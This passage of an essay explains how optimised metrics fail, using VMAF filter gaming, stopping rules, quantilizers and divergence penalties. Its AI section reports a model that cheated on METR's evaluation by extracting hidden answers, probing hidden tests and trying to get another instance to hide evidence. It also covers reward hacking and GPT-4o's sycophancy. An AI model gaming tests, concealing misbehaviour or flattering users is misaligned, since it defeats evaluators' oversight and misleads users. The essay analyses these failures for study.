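The 1.75% threshold is itself a metric that companies could exploit. A company with a suspect optimisation could search thousands of programs for one that happens to run 1.8% faster. Finding one wouldn't clear the optimisation if SPEC could show that it depended on the benchmark, because the third step would then apply. But showing this may require knowing how the compiler works internally. SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest, though it requires reproducible results and encourages peer review. The rules are only five months old, so it is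 too early to judge them.

### Higher video scores without better pictures

Netflix's *VMAF* (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) scores how good a compressed video looks compared with the original. It combines several measurements of the picture, with weights learned from people's ratings, and normally runs from 0 to 100. Companies use it to compare *encoders*, the programs that compress video. An encoder's developers can therefore benefit from adding a filter that raises VMAF, even if it doesn't make the video look better to viewers.

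*On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), written for Netflix, explains why such filters work. One of VMAF's components estimates how much of the original's information survives, and includes a gain factor g for local contrast. Compression usually blurs the picture, so g is below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 makes g 1.5, and the altered picture then scores higher than the original on this component. Extra contrast also raises the score on a second component, which measures lost detail.

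Netflix answered with a version called "no enhancement gain" (NEG). It caps g at 1 and puts a similar limit on the second component, so contrast beyond the original's earns nothing. Li tried both versions on one frame of a test video, with the usual ceiling of 100 switched off:

| Frame | Ordinary VMAF | NEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, compared with itself | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
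| Contrast increased by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with the libaom encoder | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom's VMAF tuning | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows use the same quality setting, and NEG reverses their order. On two sets of ordinary compressed videos, NEG scores matched viewers' ratings about as well as VMAF scores did.

Li points out that viewers may like moderate sharpening, and that ordinary VMAF goes wrong by continuing to reward excessive sharpening. It would therefore be unfair to treat every filter as cheating. Google added the VMAF tuning to libaom openly, and Li writes that Netflix respects the effort. NEG is for people who want to compare compression alone.

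*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) tests both versions much harder than earlier work, which had raised VMAF by 5–6% with simple contrast and sharpening filters. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far, to tune filters on 618 videos. The most effective filter, a form of local contrast enhancement, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. VMAF is usually capped at 100, so a video that already scored close to 100 could not gain this much, but compressed videos often score low enough to leave room for an increase.

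In a viewing test, 114 people compared original and filtered versions of six videos. They preferred the original to the filtered version in 58.3% of direct comparisons, although the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average. The exception was a tone-mapping filter, which redistributes light and dark. It raised the scores and was also the viewers' favourite, ahead of the original. Viewers were choosing the more attractive picture, which is not always the more faithful one, so their votes are also an imperfect measure of an encoder's quality.

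NEG was harder to game than VMAF, but the best combination of filters still raised it by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos. The researchers judged that the NEG-tuned videos looked better than the VMAF-tuned ones. Fora Soft, a software company, says in a timeline that NEG allows encoder comparisons that sharpening cannot game, although sharpening was half of the combination that raised NEG most.

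AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, a change to libaom's code, lets the encoder optimise for the counter-metric, NEG, as well. Netflix has switched NEG on by default in a new version of VMAF, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026), who announced the new version in June in *VMAF v1*, say it also penalises visible compression faults that the old one underrated. A search like the one in 2021 would test whether v1 resists tuning better than its predecessor.

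### Cheating on an AI evaluation

Intel's engineers and libaom's developers are people with employers, so it is natural to call them other parties. It is less clear whether an AI system that exploits a metric is an adversary or just a strong optimiser.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with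 the same software.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure gives too low an estimate if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three estimates.

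METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for cobra effects, any AI system trained on a metric seems to count as an adversary. Training adds the metric, M, to the system's existing goals. If it had none, its only goal is now M, which is not the regulator's goal. But by that reading the archive's deduplication script is also an adversary, and the category covers nearly everything.

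A narrower test is whether the system takes the regulator into account. An ordinary search finds a loophole by trial and error and uses it until somebody closes it. An adversary also works out where the checks are and avoids them. There is some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol acts as an adversary in this sense. METR observed it reasoning substantially about the evaluation environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

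But a system that hides its cheating may have no aim beyond a high score. If training penalises only the cheating that developers detect, hidden cheating scores better than open cheating, and an optimiser will tend towards it. METR's results establish that the model exploited the tests but not why, because METR concentrated on what the model could do. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

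METR finds it somewhat reassuring that this model's faults were so visible, since it suggests OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If a later model cheats far less, that is good news if the model is an ordinary optimiser and the developers have closed its loopholes. But METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection, and says that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

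### Is the category too broad?

A critic in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is much broader than the other variants and is defined by who takes part, while the regressional and extremal variants are defined by statistics. The critic came to think this mismatch was probably unavoidable, but still wanted to divide the category by how an incentive goes wrong.

A metric can fail because its highest reward is in the wrong place, or because the incentives on the way to the right place are bad. Suppose a tax takes 10% of all income up to $50,000, and 15% of the whole income for anyone who earns more. Somebody earning $50,000 keeps $45,000, and would have to earn about $52,940 to keep the same amount at the higher rate. A sensible person would therefore turn down a small raise, without being anyone's adversary. The critic also describes an AI agent that collected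 mostly penalties while learning to cross a room, so it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the exercise with a reward of zero.

Other agents, such as executives who earn bonuses for reported profits and inflate the reports, control the information the regulator receives. The snapshot ratios would be another example of this.

Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had described the adversarial variant as less clear than the others and in need of more work. In a later paper he tried to classify failures that involve several parties, but he admits he was "less successful" than he hoped at removing the confusion. His main conclusion was that every such failure is also one of the single-party kinds, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. These failures don't always involve a regulator and someone working for the regulator. For example, if forty departments each keep one spare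 copy of everything on shared disks, the disks fill up even though nobody is trying to exploit a metric.

Much of the objection is fair. Counting snapshots is metric manipulation, for example, and a filter that pushes contrast far beyond anything in VMAF's training data produces an extremal error. The statistics would be the same if a bug had caused either one.

In a case labelled adversarial, other parties may exploit the metric again after the designer repairs it. When Netflix published the formula for NEG, for example, it also showed encoder developers what to optimise next. By contrast, a bug in the archive's savings tool stays fixed when the designer publishes the corrected formula.

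## Ways to keep an optimised proxy useful

Every remedy for Goodhart's law has a drawback, usually that it takes up the time of the people the system serves or reduces the gain from optimising. Most remedies also work against only one or two of the law's variants, so it helps to identify the variant before choosing a remedy.

### Diagnosing the variant

Suppose the hypothetical archive's software has settled on a layout with excellent storage savings, and readers hate it. (The archive's figures are still invented.) Four tests help to find the cause:

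| Test | Telling result | Likely variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the layout again on fresh data | The savings shrink towards the average | Regressional |
| Repeat the search with less pressure | Readers do better with a lower-scoring layout | Extremal |
| Find an existing collection with the same score | Readers do better there than in the one the script edited | Causal |
| Ask contractors for new layouts without telling them the metric | High savings go with usability again | Adversarial |

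None of these tests is conclusive. Measuring again exposes only errors that change between measurements, so it won't catch a layout that saves space because its scans compress well, since that layout will save as much next time. Heavy-tailed errors can also make readers better off when there is less optimisation pressure, and more than one test may come out positive.

Neth also notes that usability can fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, such as a fault in the search engine in the same week. Leaving one department's folders untouched gives the designer a baseline.

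All but the first test require measuring readers, but detecting serious damage takes far fewer retrievals than detecting a slight decline. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 94% to 80% takes only about 90 retrievals on each layout, or 24 people at the Sheffield study's rate, while detecting a fall from 94% to 90% takes about 720.

### A storage budget and a test with readers

The simplest change is to set a limit on the archive's disk use, say 250 GB, instead of maximising savings. Among the layouts that fit, the owner then chooses the one in which readers are most successful at finding documents.

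The budget only needs to be roughly right. In the two-feature model, where G = √m + √u and m + u can be at most 10, if the owner fixes savings anywhere from 3 to 7 and uses the rest for usability aids, G is at least 4.38, which is 98% of the best possible 4.47. Maximising savings gives a G of 3.16.

A budget doesn't control how the software meets it, though. Software that has reached 250 GB gains nothing by deleting more titles, but it may have deleted some to get there, and it has no reason to restore them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward function to designing the constraints. That objection is fair for an AI system that would need hundreds of constraints, but it matters less for the archive, whose owner already knows what disks cost.

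The test with readers is also a proxy, so choosing a layout by its score brings back the regressional effect. If five layouts all have a true success rate of 94% and readers try 90 retrievals on each, the best of the five scores will average 96.7%, purely by luck. To get an unbiased figure, the owner has to test the winner again with new readers. Those readers should also look for different documents, because the software may end up giving good titles only to the 90 used in the first test.

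### A second measure for the winner

A second measure can do the same job if its errors are independent of those in the measure used to pick the winner. For the archive, it might be the number of documents that readers ask colleagues to email them.

Suppose each of two measures equals the goal value G plus its own error, and G and both errors have variance 1. If the first measure is used to pick the best of 100 layouts, the chosen layout averages 3.55 on that measure. Its average goal value is 1.77, and so is its average on the second measure, which serves as a check. The gap between the two measures therefore equals the whole overstatement on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the check averages 2.66 and the gap is only half the overstatement.

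When there are only two measures, using the second to help choose the layout improves the choice but leaves no measure to check it with. Picking the best of 100 layouts by the average of both measures raises the goal value from 1.77 to 2.05, but the winner's score is 3.07, and the designer can no longer detect the overstatement.

### Tracking the correlation during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried to detect a proxy's failure as it happened. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

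The share of the model's responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Many answers may have been cut off, because responses could contain at most 256 tokens, the reward for length continued beyond that limit, and the instructions put the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether this caused the drop or the model had learned to avoid answering.

During training they also recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. They tracked its correlation with the proxy over a rolling window of 128, expecting it to be near 1 if the proxy was working and to drift towards 0 or below if it was failing. The correlation ended at −0.020, which they read as no correlation.

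This is weak support for the detector, because the correlation stayed near zero throughout training. The proxy may never have tracked correct answers, in which case there was no relationship for optimisation to break. A detector that signals a problem from the start also can't be used to decide when to stop. And the correlation can fall when nothing is wrong, as it does among high-scoring options when the errors are normally distributed.

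Plotting the true reward is simpler and more informative. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, so stopping then would have saved most of the computation. Either method needs correct answers, and a designer who had them for every question could put them in the reward. Monitoring therefore makes sense when the designer can label only a sample.

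Sahoo and Shenk also scored how lawyerly each response looked, using the same three features as the proxy. This score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, and by the end nearly every response got the same high score whether or not it was right. They conclude that a diagnostic has to be "structurally independent" of the proxy it monitors. The experiment used one model and one random seed, but the arithmetic about correlated errors leads to the same advice.

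### Stopping early

A designer who can't measure the goal during optimisation may still be able to work out when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how much the proxy and the goal can differ.

A single point in space can represent everything a system does, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction, and the further the point lies in that direction, the higher the reward. An optimiser moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, then moves it along the boundary, which may take it away from the goal.

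Let θ be the largest angle there could be between the proxy's direction and the goal's. If the optimiser is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the goal is at most φ + θ, and the goal can't fall while that sum is below 90°. Per unit of distance, the proxy rises by cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The optimiser should therefore stop when

cos φ < sin θ

The archive has the same geometry if its goal is a weighted sum. Suppose G = m + 2u, and the script again starts at (3, 3) and maximises m. The angle between proxy and goal is about 63°, and its sine is 0.89. The script first uses spare resources to move to (7, 3), and the proxy rises at its full rate of 1. From there it can only trade aids for savings, which raises the proxy by 0.71 per unit of distance. That is below 0.89, so the script stops at (7, 3), where G is 13. Continuing to (10, 0) would have reduced G to 10.

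The rule depends on the designer's estimate of θ. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 40°, with a sine of 0.64, would have let the script continue. Too much caution also leads to worse results. If the goal had really been 2m + u, stopping at (7, 3) would have given 17 instead of 20.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments. Optimising the proxy fully made the true reward fall from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the roughly four-fifths of experiments where full optimisation caused no fall, stopping early could only lose reward. The researchers recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

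Karwowski and colleagues had also built both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. For a real system, someone would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. The researchers warn that if the estimate is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

Neth considers a less demanding version, in which people stop the optimiser when they notice things getting worse, build a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether things are improving, not how good they are. But even that can be hard to know, and the harm may appear late. If the script deletes the archive's titles in March, the loss may go unnoticed until a reader needs the 2021 lease in November. Neth also points out that things may get worse from the first step, so stopping doesn't guarantee an improvement on the starting point, and that an AI system might not let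 people switch it off.

The exact stopping point may not matter much where the peak is broad, as it was in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves.

### Picking at random from the top

A *quantilizer* limits the search by adding randomness to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents it as Jessica Taylor's safer alternative to systems that maximise expected utility. The announcement gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and does so with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

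The quantilizer ranks the options in the baseline by their proxy values, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Each option it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, so no kind of outcome can become more than 1/q times as likely. If 1% of baseline layouts are disastrous, a pick from the top 10% is disastrous at most 10% of the time, and reaches that rate only if every disastrous layout scores in the top 10%.

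| Fraction kept | Highest possible risk of disaster | Average goal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no selection) | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 100% | 1.88 |

The last column is calculated by assuming normal errors with the same variance as the goal and excluding the disasters. Best-of-10 has a worst-case risk of 9.6%, nearly the same as the top tenth, but a lower average goal value of 1.09.

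The guarantee is useful because the designer doesn't need to know which layouts are disastrous or why. For example, the faulty savings tool hugely inflates the score of one layout in 1,000. Choosing the highest scorer from 10,000 layouts almost always selects an affected one, whereas choosing at random from the top tenth selects one 1% of the time.

However, a quantilizer's results depend on its baseline, the layouts it draws from. If a script generated those layouts and most have no titles, a random pick from the top tenth will probably have none either. If contractors supply the layouts, they control the baseline. The risk also accumulates over repeated picks. Ten independent picks, each with a 10% risk of disaster, have about a 65% chance of leading to at least one.

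A quantilizer is largely just a weak optimiser, since choosing the top tenth amounts to only 3.3 bits of selection. If an excellent layout occurs once in a million baseline samples, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth will find one at most once in 100,000 picks on average.

### Penalising departures from the baseline

Instead of using a fixed fraction, the designer can subtract a penalty that grows as the optimiser moves away from the baseline. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback does this, but it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on a formal definition of reward hacking.

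They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*, the system's behaviour before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

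This definition excludes rewards that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and results that are merely mediocre. Under it, maximising savings counts as hacking for the archive that starts at (3, 3), but not for the neglected one at (1, 1), which ends up better than it began.

Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which averages how many times more likely each returned option has become, then subtracts 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. For a pick from the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the KL divergence is 2.3.

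The reason for choosing χ² takes only a few lines. Measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations from their baseline averages. The proxy then equals r times the goal plus an error that is uncorrelated with the goal in the baseline and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Optimisation can raise the average error, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't raise it by more than √χ² of the error's standard deviations. Subtracting this worst case from the gain in the proxy gives

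gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

An optimiser that maximises the right-hand side can't do worse than the baseline, because staying at the baseline gives zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy with a higher correlation r needs a weaker penalty.

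With a normally distributed proxy, picking from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations on average, and √χ² is 3. If r = 0.9, the goal's average is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.50 standard deviations. If r is below about 0.81, the formula doesn't guarantee any rise. Picking from the top half instead guarantees a rise down to about r = 0.60.

The difference between a χ² penalty and a KL penalty is clearest when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example, making errors above a million far more common produces a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 100 million. The χ² penalty gives this protection only if the proxy has finite variance in the baseline, which the heaviest tails rule out.

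The usual KL penalty compares only the actions two systems would take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which include how often each situation arises. Suppose an agent behaves like a careful archivist except that, once in 10,000 actions, it deletes all the titles. Its actions are almost identical to the archivist's, but it spends most of its time in an archive without titles.

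Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network trained to tell the two systems' behaviour apart. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. In all four, optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and penalising differences in occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. χ² divergence often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to penalty strength.

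These results are encouraging, but someone still has to estimate r. The archive's designer could time readers on 30 existing layouts, which is practical because it only has to be done once. But a measured correlation of 0.9 from 30 layouts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.95, and at the lower end the guarantee for the top tenth no longer holds. The penalty also rules out anything the baseline never does, including new ideas that readers would love, because χ² is then infinite.

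### When a weak optimiser gains from a bad proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general case for limiting optimisation, proving that a proxy can be useful under weak optimisation even if strong optimisation of it would be ruinous.

They compare an AI system's results with what they call *contemporary value*, the best that a policy can achieve on average without any information about the environment or what people want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does no harm, but a highly capable one that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world in ways people would hate. Results count as catastrophic if they fall below a threshold between these two outcomes.

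One theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a full optimiser to stay above that threshold. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of what is achievable. The minimum grows as particular outcomes become harder to bring about, because the proxy then has to rank many alternatives correctly. Marklund and colleagues argue that in realistic settings the required amount of information would be prohibitive.

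That depends on the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale whose maximum is 1, the figure for arbitrary optimisation (its average value plus half a standard deviation) is 0.01, and a capable system could bring about any given outcome with probability at most one in a million. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which is less than many novels. The requirement becomes astronomical only if good outcomes are far rarer or far harder to reach. The independence assumption is also strong, since a person who dislikes one blackout presumably dislikes others. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement may remain large.

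The more hopeful theorem, which they name *Goldilocks' Law*, rests on other assumptions:

- There are finitely many policies and outcomes.
- The optimiser knows the environment, and maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for leaving a baseline.
- The baseline is an even mixture of all the policies that look best without any information, and there is some chance that these differ in how good they really are.

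Then, however small the limit on information, there is some proxy within that limit and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system improves on the current value. For example, if two layouts look equally good in advance, a hint that is right 51% of the time is slightly better than tossing a coin, as long as the optimiser uses it only to choose between those two.

The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not that every proxy has such a level, and it gives no method for finding either. The gain may be tiny. The inequality with χ² is more useful in practice because it applies to any proxy with a known positive correlation. An optimiser that shifts probabilities slightly towards higher-scoring options, in proportion to their scores, is guaranteed a positive gain however small r is.

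### Several, changing and secret metrics

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim discusses secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the metric after the fact as ways to make gaming harder. Suppose the archive's owner has five measures of a good layout, and a contractor knows how to fake one of them. If the owner picks one measure at random after the contractor delivers, faking works a fifth of the time.

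Keeping a metric secret is less useful when the optimiser is a program. A program that receives a score for each attempt can raise its score without knowing the formula, so hiding the metric means withholding the scores too. The metric can then be used to check the results, but not as the optimiser's target. Hidden tests may not stay hidden, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Using several metrics at once helps with errors that they don't share. As an example of requiring good results on a whole set of proxies, Neth cites Coste and colleagues (2023), who used ensembles of reward models against over-optimisation. If each measure has the same error variance as before, averaging five of them raises the goal value of the best of 100 layouts from 1.77 to 2.29 when their errors are independent, but only to 1.98 when half of the error variance is common to all five. If none of the five measures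 covers titles, the script will still delete them. Neth likewise objects that a set of proxies can still omit what nobody is able to measure.

The designer could also change the proxy as optimisation proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version always measures the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and holds the rest constant. They prove that this leads to the best feasible state if Compactness holds. At (9, 1), another unit of usability aids is worth 0.50 to the archive's readers and another unit of savings is worth 0.17, so the script should now trade savings for aids.

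Neth finds the assumptions too strong. The designer must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may be needed at some point. The designer must also know how much each feature matters, which requires measuring the goal, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Finally, the features outside the proxy must stay constant, although the designer may be unable to observe them. Neth still accepts the broader point that changing the proxy sometimes avoids failure.

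Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do this with less measurement if it kept learning what people want while it works and asked about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorems cover only proxies that the designer fixes in advance, so they don't establish how much this approach would help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a bad update despite having several checks that looked independent. The update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

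OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings were a sensible signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a metric to a target can therefore do harm by diluting the others.

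Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and launched the update.

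The A/B test was probably a poor check because its errors were correlated with those of the new reward signal. The test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the reward signal came from the same kind of rating, so both would rise if users rewarded flattery. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's written principles say it should.

OpenAI calls the launch "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It now commits to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy. That seems right, though one case is not enough to show how much weight testers' impressions deserve. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

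OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The archive's owner could recover as quickly only by keeping a copy of the deleted titles, which would take up 100 MB.
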